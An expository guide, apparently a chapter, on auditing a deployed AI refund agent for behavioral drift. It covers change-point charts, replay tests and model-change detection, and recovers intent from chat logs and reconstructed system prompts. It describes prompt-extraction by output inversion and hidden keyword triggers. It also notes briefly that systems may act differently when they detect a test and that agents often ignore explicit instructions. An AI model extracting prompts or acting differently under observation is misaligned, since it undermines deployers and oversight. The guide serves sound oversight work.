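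The method assumes that behavior changed once, suddenly. A gradual change produces a broad hump with no clear date. If there were several sudden changes, the auditor can split the record at the largest one and search each part again. Once there is good evidence of a change, the auditor should not combine the parts before and after it into one baseline, because their average would not describe the system's behavior in either period.

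**False alarms.** The more points a chart has, the more likely one is to cross a limit by chance. If each point has probability p of doing so, the chance of at least one false alarm among m independent points is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. For normally distributed data and limits at three standard errors, Jones-Farmer and colleagues put this chance at 7.8% for 30 points and 12.6% for 50.

Approval rates may also vary more from week to week than these formulas predict, for instance because of sales and holidays. The limits will then be too narrow. The auditor can compare the actual spread of the weekly rates with the predicted spread and widen the limits if necessary.

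Jones-Farmer and colleagues advise against automatically deleting a week that falls outside the limits. If the approval rate jumped to 80% in one week because the retailer had recalled a faulty kettle, the auditor can leave that week out of the baseline. If nobody can explain the jump, it may be part of the agent's normal behavior or the first sign of the change.

### Replaying old requests

Logs can show that approvals rose for similar requests, but the requests may still differ in some way. The auditor can remove this difference by replaying requests from the spring with the current agent and comparing its decisions with the logged ones. If the old version is still available, the auditor can run both versions on the same requests.

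Before replaying the refund agent's work, the auditor must disconnect the payment tool so that the agent doesn't issue real refunds. The order lookup should return what it returned in the spring, and the agent should see the original date, or every order will look months older than it was.

The wording should stay exactly as the customer wrote it, including mistakes. When Nicholson made small changes to prompts at temperature zero, the number of distinct answers from one model more than doubled, to 57% of the number of runs.

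A conversation is harder to replay than a single message. If the current agent asks for a photograph where the old one asked for an order number, the customer's logged reply no longer fits. One solution is to replay each conversation only up to the point where the old agent made its decision, and have the current agent decide from there. This tests how the agent decides on given information, but not how it collects that information.

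The sample should include requests that the old agent approved as well as those it refused. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the agent decided change-of-mind claims by tossing a coin. If the auditor replayed only the 700 claims the agent had refused, the agent would now approve about 350 of them, even though its behavior hadn't changed.

Kaplan's experiments show roughly what precision to expect. They used 30 questions on self-interested behavior, each in six wordings, and compared a model's answers before and after fine-tuning question by question. With reasoning on, one model gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, and the test could detect a shift of about 3 points. Where answers varied more, the smallest detectable shift was about 6.5 to 11 points. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and little from the AI grader, so extra questions would improve precision more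 than a better grader. Readings from an unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so it is better to run both versions on the same setup where possible.

Replay can also help identify the cause. Suppose the present agent approves 60% of the spring's change-of-mind claims. The auditor could rerun those claims using the spring's model version with the current prompt and tools. If approvals stay at 60%, the new model is probably not responsible, and the prompt or the tools are more likely causes. If approvals fall back to 50%, the model update is the more likely cause, though it may have acted together with the new prompt. The auditor cannot check this without the old prompt.

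The replay only works while the old model is available, and in 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept dated snapshots of its models for only a few months. An auditor who suspects a model update should therefore run the replay first.

### Tests for comparing two versions

An auditor who replays requests must decide how many are enough. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Richter, He and colleagues developed a test that lets the auditor stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They call the task of detecting changes in a model's behavior behavioral shift auditing.

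The test needs a scoring function, which gives each answer a number from 0 to 1 for the behavior of interest, such as how toxic it is. Both versions answer the same prompt, which yields an old score b and a new score b′. The test then treats the evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that the versions differ. The gambler starts with wealth of 1, and each prompt multiplies it by:

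S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores are typical of the old version and which of the new. It bets on each pair of scores before training on it. The tolerance ε lets the auditor ignore differences too small to matter.

If the true difference is within the tolerance, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, the auditor declares a change only when the wealth reaches 20. This guarantee holds however often the auditor checks. With an ordinary test, repeated checking would raise the risk of a false alarm.

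Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models and produced ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 samples per run. Larger changes took fewer samples to detect. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. In a separate translation experiment, about 100 samples were nearly always enough to tell Llama 3 from a much better translator.

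Setting the tolerance takes judgment. Richter and colleagues measured how far a harmless change, such as different sampling settings, moved the scores, and used that distance as the tolerance. An auditor could do the same with the refund agent.

The test needs answers from the old version, but its formula uses only one scored answer per prompt, so logged decisions could stand in for a version that no longer exists, with approvals scored as 1 and refusals as 0. Richter and colleagues warn that the test is not designed to find very isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that affects a few unusual prompts. It also depends on the scoring function, and behaviors such as deception are hard to score from a prompt and a reply.

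**Detecting a changed model.** Sometimes the auditor only wants to know whether the provider changed the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that does this using very few tokens (words or parts of words). It uses border inputs, prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, a model normally picks the same first token each time, but on a border input it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

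The method has two stages:

1. Send many short prompts three times each, and keep those that produce more than one answer. Sample each of these border inputs 50 times as a reference.
2. Later, sample five border inputs three times each and compare the answers with the reference.

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on small, deliberate changes to nine open models. It scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing method that also used only a model's output scored 0.88 and would cost $67 a year.

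They also searched 131 commercial endpoints (addresses where providers serve models) and found border inputs on 78% of them. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified lasting changes on eight. Together AI's change log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model.

B3IT can't show whether a change affected refunds, or in which direction. It is also sensitive to hardware and software changes that may make no practical difference. And because it uses so few samples, it could easily miss a fault that affects only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs of this kind, which degraded up to 16% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025.

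The main obstacle for an audit is that someone must have collected the reference samples before the change. An auditor who starts in October cannot use B3IT to date a July update, but it is still worth starting then to catch the next one. Other people's records may supply the missing samples. *ChatLog* (2023), for instance, contains ChatGPT's daily or monthly answers to the same benchmark questions. If the model's weights are public, the auditor can also compare the provider's version with a trusted copy.

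### Using early behavior as the baseline

Some methods use the system's first outputs as the baseline, so they don't need a separate one. The self-starting CUSUM is an example from industry. A CUSUM, or cumulative sum, adds up small departures from the normal level until the total is too large to be chance. An ordinary CUSUM needs the normal level in advance, but the self-starting version estimates it from the data so far and updates the estimate with each new reading.

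Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, set out the steps. Let Xₙ be the nth reading, here the approval rate for change-of-mind claims in week n. After at least three warm-up readings:

- Compare the new reading with the mean μ̂ₙ₋₁ and standard deviation σ̂ₙ₋₁ of all earlier ones: Wₙ = (Xₙ − μ̂ₙ₋₁) / σ̂ₙ₋₁.
- Convert the result to a standard normal score, which corrects for the uncertainty of an estimate from few readings: Uₙ = Φ⁻¹(Fₙ₋₂(Wₙ√((n − 1)/n))). Here F is the cumulative t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal one.
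- Add the score to a running total that starts at zero and cannot fall below it: D = max(0, previous D + Uₙ − δ). The allowance δ stops small random excesses from building up.

The chart signals a change when D crosses a limit. This version detects increases, and a second total with the signs reversed detects decreases. The method assumes that the readings are independent and normally distributed, which is roughly reasonable for weekly rates from 100 claims. Lombard and Hawkins point to rank-based versions for data that do not fit these assumptions.

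In the refund example, suppose the weekly rate had a standard deviation of 5 points around its average of 50%. The first week at 60% would give a W of 2.0. That week then becomes part of the estimate, so the second week at 60% gives about 1.7 and the third about 1.5. The longer the new behavior lasts, the more normal it looks, so a chart that doesn't signal early may never signal.

For this reason, Jones-Farmer and colleagues recommend self-starting charts only when data arrive slowly and little history exists. The retailer has complete logs since January, so searching every split is the better way to date the change. A self-starting chart would suit an agent that handles a few cases a week, or one whose early logs are gone.

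In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) applies a similar idea to groups of AI agents that work together, using the first 20 interactions in each task as the baseline. An Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures, such as answer consistency and tool choice, into a score where 1 means perfectly stable. Rath counts an agent as drifting when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

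Rath reports that in 847 simulated workflows, early signs of drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and the task success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones. These results follow from the assumptions Rath built into the simulation, so they are not evidence of how often or how quickly real agents drift.

The index also has practical weaknesses. Twenty interactions are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the refund agent approved 10 of its first 20 change-of-mind claims, its true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Averaging 12 measures can also hide a serious change. No single measure counts for more than a tenth of the index, so if one fell from 1 to 0 while the others stayed at 1, the index would still be at least 0.90.

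A more basic difficulty is that a baseline from early behavior would include any fault present from the first day. Suppose the retailer wanted a 30-day limit on refunds, but the agent allowed 60 days until someone corrected it in June. Checks against a January baseline would report the correction as drift.

Jones-Farmer and colleagues describe a proposal that partly solves the problem of a process that starts badly, which is to run a self-starting chart backwards as well, from the latest reading to the first. If the agent misbehaved for its first three weeks and then settled down, the backward chart's baseline would come from the long stable period that followed, so the bad weeks would stand out. But the chart would not reveal a fault that had been there all along, because the readings would look the same in both directions.

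The auditor should therefore check the January logs against other evidence, such as the launch test that expects the agent to refuse a claim made 60 days after purchase. If the agent was paying claims on orders older than that in January, either it was already wrong or the test never reflected what the retailer wanted.

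## Recovering lost instructions from prompts and conversations

The refund agent's launch test implies a time limit of less than 60 days but doesn't show the exact limit. It may be recorded in what people wrote to each other, or to the AI tools they used, while building the agent.

### Why corrections are good evidence

People seldom write down everything they want before work starts. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 74,998 messages that developers sent to AI coding assistants. Only 5.9% asked for something new, while 24.8% asked for changes to existing or unfinished code. Another 7.2% corrected output that ran but wasn't what the developer wanted, and 6.1% set rules for the assistant's conduct, such as analyzing the code without modifying it. An auditor who reads only the opening request will miss many of these changes, corrections and rules.

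Corrections are especially useful because they pair a concrete result with a person's objection to it. The person only had to recognize that the result was wrong, not foresee the case. A correction made before launch is also independent of any later dispute.

Accepted results are weaker evidence, because people sometimes accept work without checking it closely. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Users objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. They kept 59.4% of the code the agents wrote, and 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the final code. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher figure may mean the code was better or users checked it less.

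A correction can also record a change of mind. In *Programming by Chat*, developers revised their requests both when the assistant had misunderstood them and when their own goals had changed. The auditor should therefore date each correction and treat it as evidence of what the person wanted from then on. It is evidence of earlier intent only if the wording suggests so, as in "we only ever" or "as I said".

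### Turning messages into requirements

Suppose the auditor finds a chat thread from January 8, a week before the refund agent went live. The engineer had posted the agent's decisions on ten trial requests. In one, the agent had refunded a pair of boots 45 days after purchase, and the manager who commissioned the agent objected. The table shows what the auditor can learn from this thread and a later message. The example is invented.

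| Dated passage | Requirement | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| January 8, manager, about the boots: "No, we only take returns within 30 days" | Refuse change-of-mind refunds after 30 days | Whether the 30 days start at purchase or delivery |
| January 8, manager: "Broken stuff is different, just refund it" | Refund damaged goods | Whether any time limit applies |
| January 8, manager: "Go ahead", in reply to the engineer's list of planned changes | Ask for a photograph if a damage claim exceeds $100 | Whether the manager read that item on the list |
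| February 3, manager: "Christmas presents can come back until the end of the month" | Accept returned Christmas presents until February 28 | How the agent should recognize a present |

The manager's correction is much better evidence of a 30-day limit than the help page, which somebody edited after finance complained. The correction also fits the launch test, but it does not show that the limit still applied in July, when approvals rose. The auditor therefore has to check whether later messages changed the limit.

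Each requirement points to a passage that someone else can check. For short replies, the passage has to include whatever the person was replying to, since "Go ahead" is unclear by itself. The tool in *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI-written code by linking each line to the request that produced it and the planning messages before it. For coding agents with no separate planning mode, the tool includes up to five earlier messages that changed no files.

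Tracybot also keeps the earlier conversations about a line of code when a later conversation changes that line, and marks an exported decision as superseded once none of its code remains. An auditor can do the same by hand. For example, the exception for Christmas presents should stay on the list with an end date, because it explains why the agent was right to pay some late claims in February. In a survey, 21 of 24 participants rated Tracybot's grouping of messages favorably as a clear way to represent a developer's intent, but they judged it from screenshots and had not used the tool.

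The auditor also has to separate what people asked for from what the system did. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) describes a way to turn recorded agent sessions into new tasks. Its method uses the agent's actions and files to interpret a request, but keeps only requirements that the user stated. That rule would probably exclude the photograph requirement, because the engineer proposed it and the manager only agreed. A reasonable compromise is to keep it but label it "accepted, not stated".

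A language model can do the first pass through a long record, but someone has to check its work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used GPT-5.4 to find cases in 20,574 coding sessions where a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. The model had to support each case with quotations and their turn numbers. The researchers then checked whether the quotations supported the claims, and only 16,118 of the 29,896 cases (53.9%) passed. Two human experts reviewed 200 of the cases that passed and judged 93% to be genuine.

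The rejected records often had one of two faults. Either the model had applied its own standard for how an agent should behave, although the developer had not complained, or it had marked the agent as wrong about something that depended on files or tool calls missing from the log. An auditor of the refund agent should watch for the first fault in particular, because a model trained on thousands of refund policies might add a rule that customers must return goods in their original packaging, even if nobody at the retailer ever mentioned packaging.

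Tang and colleagues could not see corrections that developers made silently, such as by fixing the code themselves. At the retailer, an employee may similarly have reversed a bad refund in the payment system without telling anyone, so manual reversals are worth collecting along with the messages.

### AfterVibe: testing a recovered specification

Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, tested whether a specification recovered after the work was finished contained enough information to redo it. They did this at Meta, using records of "vibe coding", in which a developer describes what they want in conversation and an AI agent writes the code.

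For each task, AfterVibe takes the conversation and the resulting code change. The researchers began with 122 sessions from a single week, all ending with the company accepting the code. They managed to grade the original code in 81 of these and kept the 72 in which it passed.

The method then has three stages:

1. A language model reads the conversation and the code and writes a specification. It covers the purpose of the change, the decisions that any version must preserve, and facts that a newcomer could not discover from the surrounding code, such as thresholds. A checklist of required behavior follows. The model leaves out code and file names unless they are essential and undiscoverable, or the developer explicitly asked for them.
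2. A second agent receives the specification and the software as it stood before the change. It sees neither the conversation nor the original code, and writes its own version.
3. Three AI graders compare the rebuilt code with the original and with what the developer asked for.

The graders' results combine into a score out of 6:

score = 3 × tests + 2 × conditions + alignment

"Tests" is the share of the session's own tests the rebuilt code passes, and "conditions" is the share of a list of yes-or-no requirements it meets. "Alignment" is 1 if a grader judges the rebuilt code equivalent to the original, given the conversation, and 0 otherwise.

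The conditions come from the conversation, the original code and the developer's summary for reviewers. None come from the recovered specification, because that would make the check circular. The model that extracts the conditions has to tag each one with its source and reword any that only one implementation could meet. Both rules would suit the refund agent's list of requirements.

One task shows how the score works. A developer had rewritten a tool that deletes leftover records. An agent working only from the developer's summary passed neither of the two tests, met 3 of the 12 conditions and failed on alignment, for a score of 3 × 0 + 2 × 3/12 + 0 = 0.5. An agent working from the AfterVibe specification scored 6. The summary was accurate, but it left out rules that a reviewer could see in the code and someone rebuilding the tool would need to be told, such as counting failed attempts to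 read a record separately from failed attempts to delete it.

The table gives the overall results. The percentages are the shares of tasks that passed each grader.

| Specification | Mean score | Tests | Conditions | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own summary | 4.23 | 60.0% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| AfterVibe | 5.06 | 72.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% |
| AfterVibe after refinement | 5.74 | – | – | – |

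Despite the average of 5.06, only 54.4% of tasks passed all three graders. The specifications were also more than three times as long as the summaries, but length does not seem to explain their whole advantage. When Paltenghi and Chandra asked for much shorter specifications, these averaged about the same length as the summaries and still scored 4.81.

More detail raised the score, partly because it let the second agent copy more of the answer. Specifications that kept file names and code snippets scored 5.55, but they repeated 62.6% of the distinctive names and values in the original code, compared with 38.6% for the standard version. An audit carries a similar risk, because a very detailed description of the refund agent's behavior would let someone reproduce that behavior but wouldn't show what the retailer wanted.

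The 31 tasks that had scored below 6 went through refinement. A model compared the rebuilt code with the original, looked for what the specification had left unclear, and rewrote the specification. After up to three rounds, the researchers kept the best-scoring version for each task, and 26 of the 31 improved. Some of this gain is probably luck, because scores for the same specification typically varied with a standard deviation of about 0.5, and keeping the best of several runs can only raise the average.

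The researchers also checked that the graders could detect bad code. As negative controls, they ran each task's conditions and tests on code that should fail them.

| Code under test | Passed conditions | Passed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original with about half the changes removed | 47.0% | 42.4% |
| Software before the change | 0.0% | 58.0% |
| Code from an unrelated task | 1.4% | 51.4% |

The conditions almost never passed code that had nothing to do with the request, but they passed code with half its changes missing in 47% of cases. Many of the tests existed before the change and only checked, for example, that the software still compiled. Because tests are worth 3 of the 6 points, an agent that did nothing would have scored at least 3 on 58% of tasks. A score of 5.06 is still well above 3, but a score of 3 is poor evidence that a specification captured anything.

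### Applying the method to a deployed agent

Paltenghi and Chandra had two things an auditor often lacks: a full record of the conversation and finished code that people had already accepted. The accepted code could fill gaps in the conversation and gave the graders something to compare with. Nobody at the retailer has accepted the refund agent's present behavior. A model asked to write a specification from the January messages and the October logs might well treat the generous refunds as a requirement.

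The auditor would be safer pairing the January messages with results that someone approved at the time, such as the trial decisions after the manager's corrections. If no such results survive, the auditor can still list requirements from the messages alone, but AfterVibe's scores do not indicate how complete that list would be. The scores also come from one company's programming tasks, whose original code had passed the graders.

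Separate attempts can also agree and still be wrong. Paltenghi and Chandra had the second agent rebuild each task three times and compared the results in pairs, using a measure of shared character sequences that runs from 0 to 1. Pairs in which both versions passed had an average similarity of 0.888. Pairs in which both failed were almost as similar, at 0.856. The researchers conclude that a gap in a specification tends to lead different runs to the same mistake.

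That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because the comparison counted any score below 5.5 as a failure. Many failed versions were probably mostly correct, and some of the similarity would come from the parts they got right. Still, the figures show that agreement between runs is a poor sign of correctness. The same language model also did all the work, from writing the specifications to rebuilding the code, which makes shared assumptions more likely.

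Suppose the auditor gives three AI agents the requirement to refuse change-of-mind refunds after 30 days, and all three count from the date of purchase. The manager may have meant the date of delivery. The agents agree because they make the same assumption about the start date, so adding a fourth would not help. Unless another message specifies the start date, the auditor has to leave it open. Broader checks on a reconstruction also need evidence that was not used to write it.

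### Estimating a lost system prompt

The retailer's old system prompt would answer many of these questions. The auditor should first check whether any logging tool, backup or test environment saved a copy. If none did, the auditor may be able to estimate the prompt from the replies the agent gave while in use, a task researchers call language model inversion.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained a small language model called output2prompt to reconstruct a system prompt from replies generated under it. They trained it on 25,000 system prompts that GPT-3.5 had written from the names and descriptions of real chatbots, with 64 replies for each prompt. The method needs only the text of the replies, not access to the inner workings of the model that wrote them.

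Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, use an existing language model and no training. Their method works by trial and error:

1. Show the model five replies to the same prompt and ask it for five candidate prompts.
2. Run each candidate, and measure how many words the new reply shares with each of the five originals.
3. Score the candidate as (mean + maximum) / 2 of those five measurements. The maximum is there because a good candidate may produce a reply that closely matches one original but not the others.
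4. Ask the model how the new reply differs from the originals, and have it revise the candidate accordingly.
5. Keep the best candidates and repeat.

Using several replies helps separate the prompt from the details of any one reply. When the model saw only one reply to a request for start-up ideas, it added customer service and cybersecurity to the recovered prompt because that reply happened to mention them.

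The refund agent's instructions would be harder to recover than the prompts in either experiment. Zhang and colleagues recovered system prompts by asking each chatbot to describe itself, to suggest questions and uses, and to compare itself with ChatGPT. The auditor cannot question the old agent and has only what it wrote to customers. Li and Klabjan compare several replies to one prompt, but the agent's customers sent different messages. If the old model version is still available, the auditor could adapt Li and Klabjan's method by running the spring's requests through that version with each candidate prompt.

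### What the similarity scores measure

Researchers usually judge a recovered prompt by its cosine similarity to the original. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For embeddings a and b, the similarity is:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The studies report this on a scale where 100 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. Another measure, BLEU, counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. Exact match, the strictest measure, counts only identical texts.

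The same result can look strong on one of these measures and weak on another. On prompts like those in its training data, output2prompt scored 98.1 for cosine similarity but 36.8 for BLEU. On 29 real system prompts from OpenAI's chatbot store, it scored 89.9 and 6.4. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) later tested output2prompt on 500 system prompts. It scored 91.4 for cosine similarity but reproduced none of the prompts exactly.

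The cosine figure also depends on the embedding model. On a mixed set of prompts, Li and Klabjan's method scored 90.1 with one OpenAI embedding model and 71.2 with another. These scores measure similarity, not the share of instructions the method recovered.

Newer methods do better, but mostly by using information an auditor is unlikely to have. Ye and colleagues, who had access to the weights of the model that wrote the replies, improved BLEU by an average of 4.77 points over earlier methods. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) uses the probabilities a model gives each possible next token. In one case this raised the rate of exact recovery from 17% to 60%. A deployer that logged only the text of its agent's replies could not use this method.

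In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) used a model's weights and its raw scores for possible next tokens to recover natural text of up to 17 tokens exactly. Even a short refund policy is longer than that. They also note that no existing method reliably recovers a prompt from the output text alone.

### How a close match can omit a prohibition

A recovered prompt can score well on word overlap and still lack an important instruction. Suppose the old prompt had 100 words, and ten of them told the agent to refuse change-of-mind refunds after 30 days. A method that recovered only the other 90 words would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 90%. The F1 score, which combines the two, would be 2 × 1 × 0.9 / (1 + 0.9), or about 95%, but an agent running on the recovered prompt might approve every late refund request.

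Something similar happened in Zhang and colleagues' own examples. The original prompt for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, limited it to software development, ruled out content that violates copyright and required short, impersonal answers. The recovered version correctly described a programming assistant and listed many of the tasks it could do, but it omitted all three restrictions and added a sentence about Copilot's training.

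Restrictions are hard to recover because they affect the output only when a request triggers them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as a historical analyst but switch to being a technology forecaster if the user types "CHANGE". Someone using output2prompt without knowing that keyword would recover only the historian instructions. Similarly, if no customer had mentioned a Christmas present, the refund agent's replies would contain no trace of a special rule for such presents.

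Rules about the form of an answer are also hard to recover. Li and Klabjan's method did worst on detailed prompts with restrictions such as "do not write explanations". In one test, the original prompt was an instruction to act as an artist and draw whatever object the user named, using only text characters and adding no explanation. All five replies were the same drawing of a cat. The recovered prompt was a request for a drawing of a cat, without the general rule to draw whatever the user named.

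A recovered prompt also describes what the agent did, which may differ from what its instructions required. In a study of coding failures, Tang and colleagues found violations of explicit instructions in 38.3% of cases, more than any other problem. If the refund agent was already ignoring its time limit in the spring, a prompt estimated from its spring replies would probably leave the limit out.

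Before using any of these methods, the auditor should search the old replies for reasons the agent gave to customers. If hundreds of refusals from the spring mention "our 30-day returns window", the phrase probably came from the prompt or a document the agent could read. The auditor can also cite each refusal by date, unlike a sentence in an estimated prompt.

If the auditor does estimate the old prompt, they can test the method by running it on replies from October and checking which of the current instructions it recovers. If it misses the current prompt's prohibitions, then finding none in the estimate of the old prompt is very weak evidence that the old prompt had none. The auditor should treat any rule that does appear in that estimate as a lead, and look for a message or document from the time that supports it.

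## Inferring rules and objectives from outputs

When no message or document states a rule, the auditor can try to infer one that would produce the same decisions the agent made, or infer an objective that the agent seems to pursue. The main difficulty is that the agent's outputs may not be what anyone wanted, so a specification inferred from them alone will include the agent's faults. If the refund agent wrongly paid for boots after 45 days all spring, any rule that fits the spring's decisions will allow refunds after 45 days.

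### How faults enter an inferred specification

Software researchers have faced this problem for years, because they often want specifications for programs that lack them. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of methods. Some infer a specification from a program's behavior, and these work well when people already trust the program, as Meta did when it accepted the code that AfterVibe worked from. Others start with a plain-language description of the program's purpose, which makes them better suited to programs that may contain bugs.

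In *Seeking Specifications*, Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025) tested how a language model writes specifications for faulty code. They collected 50 programs, put a subtle bug into each, and made further versions that replaced the function names with meaningless placeholders. They then asked DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, three times for a formal specification of each version.

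The model correctly identified what the programs were for in all but three of nearly 600 attempts. All three failures involved programs with both a bug and placeholder names, where the bug had made the program resemble a different but sensible one. The model also detected bugs in 110 of 150 attempts on faulty programs that kept their original names. But every reasoning trace that Granberry and colleagues examined included a statement that the model would specify the code as written.

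One program was supposed to detect palindromes, but a bug made it compare the first letter with the end-of-text marker instead of the last letter. The model identified the bug and described what the program should have done, but still wrote a specification for the faulty version. Its specifications came closer to the programmer's intent only after the researchers changed the prompt to mention possible bugs and ask for the intended behavior. The paper's introduction describes the model as almost always targeting intended behavior, which is a more favorable account than these results support.

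An auditor using a model for this work should give it the same instruction, but it will probably help less with a refund agent. Many of the test programs were textbook algorithms whose correct versions the model already knew. This retailer's refund limit isn't in any textbook, so a model told to infer the intent would probably supply a limit that is common among retailers. The three failures are also a reason for caution, because an agent that mistakenly pays claims for 60 days looks just like one with a deliberate 60-day limit.

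An earlier study, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), found a similar tendency. Its model was worse at recognizing correct test assertions when the code was buggy, because it tended to follow the code.

A fault that enters a specification can be hard to remove. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, inserted faults into 145 past changes to three open-source software projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. A language model then wrote new tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of these tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it.

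The procedure explains much of this. Like most such tools, it had the model revise each test until it passed on the code it was given, so a test that exposed the fault was treated as broken. After several later changes to the software, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their faults, though these faults were artificial and real ones may behave differently. If the retailer had a model write tests from the refund agent's October decisions, one test might require the agent to refund boots after 45 days. Anyone who later corrected the agent would see that test fail and might undo the correction.

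Starting from a description avoids this problem but catches only some faults. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that conditions language models wrote from ordinary-language descriptions caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects. These included bugs missed by Daikon, which infers rules by observing a program as it runs. The auditor should therefore learn as much as possible about the intended behavior from messages and documents before turning to the logs.

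### Why several objectives can explain the same behavior

Some methods infer an objective, rather than a rule, from the outputs. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a system by giving it a numerical reward, and the system learns behavior that earns more of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behavior and infers a reward function, a formula that scores each action or output, under which that behavior would be a good choice.

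Usually many reward functions fit the same observed behavior, which makes the objective non-identifiable. If we assume the agent always takes the best available action, even a reward that gives every action the same score fits, because every action is then equally good. Researchers can rule out this trivial answer by assuming instead that the agent takes better actions more often, but not always. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents Magnac and Thesmar's (2002) result that many reward functions still fit under this assumption.

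Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a second reward:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over the states that might come next, and β is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Both rewards lead to the same behavior. The formula adds back at each step what it subtracted at the step before, so over a whole sequence only Φ of the starting state is left. The agent cannot change where it starts, so the extra term does not favor any action.

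Suppose one refund agent earns 10 points for each case it closes correctly. A second agent earns the same 10 points, but also gains 4 when a customer sends a photograph and loses those 4 when it closes the case. If the second agent closes every case and later points count in full, the extra points cancel and its total is always what the first agent would earn for the same behavior. An auditor who inferred the second reward might conclude that the agent values photographs, and more logs could not correct the mistake because both rewards fit the same behavior.

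The agent's beliefs are another source of ambiguity. If it pays a claim 45 days after purchase, it may have a lenient goal, or it may have a strict goal and the wrong purchase date. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that behavior alone cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its model of the world without further assumptions, even in principle. The refund agent's tool calls help because they show which date the order system supplied.

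*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the assumptions that usually make an objective identifiable. The agent's behavior must stay the same over time, be optimal for the agent's objective, and not depend on how the observer collects the data. An auditor looking for drift already suspects that the first assumption is false, and so should at least analyze decisions from before and after the July change separately. The third assumption fails if the system behaves differently when it detects a test, so logs of ordinary work are safer evidence than answers to an auditor's questions.

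Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, showed non-identifiability in practice. They trained small language models to avoid toxic language, then tried to recover the reward from the outputs. Their method looked for a reward function that scored a model's outputs after this training above its outputs before it. For one model, they kept the reward function from each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these functions separated toxic from harmless text about equally well, with F1 scores above 0.80, but assigned quite different rewards. Some mainly penalized toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text.

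This variety is a problem for an audit, because an auditor who picks the most suitable version adds their own preference to the evidence. Joselowitz and colleagues regard it as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task.

### The Alignment Auditor

Some of the same researchers later developed a method that keeps the whole range of plausible rewards. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a reward in five steps:

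1. For each prompt, collect an output o⁺ from the trained model and an output o⁻ from a baseline model, which has not had the training in question.
2. Turn each output into a list of numbers, φ(o), taken from the model's internal representation of the text. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, R(o) = θ · φ(o), where θ is the list of unknown weights.
3. Assume that the trained model's output is preferred with a probability that depends on the difference in reward: P(o⁺ preferred | θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)))).
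4. Start from a prior belief that every weight is probably near zero, and update it with the pairs.
5. Split the pairs into five rounds, and use the result of each round as the starting belief for the next.

The formula in the third step is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into the probability that one item beats another. The constant α controls how strongly a difference in reward affects that probability. The probability is 50% if the two rewards are equal and 88% if α times the difference is 2.

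The fourth step combines the evidence from all N pairs by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) × P(o₁⁺ preferred | θ) × … × P(o_N⁺ preferred | θ)

The left side is the posterior, the plausibility of each set of weights given the data. A wide posterior means many different rewards still fit. The exact posterior is too hard to calculate, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with a normal distribution that treats the weights as independent.

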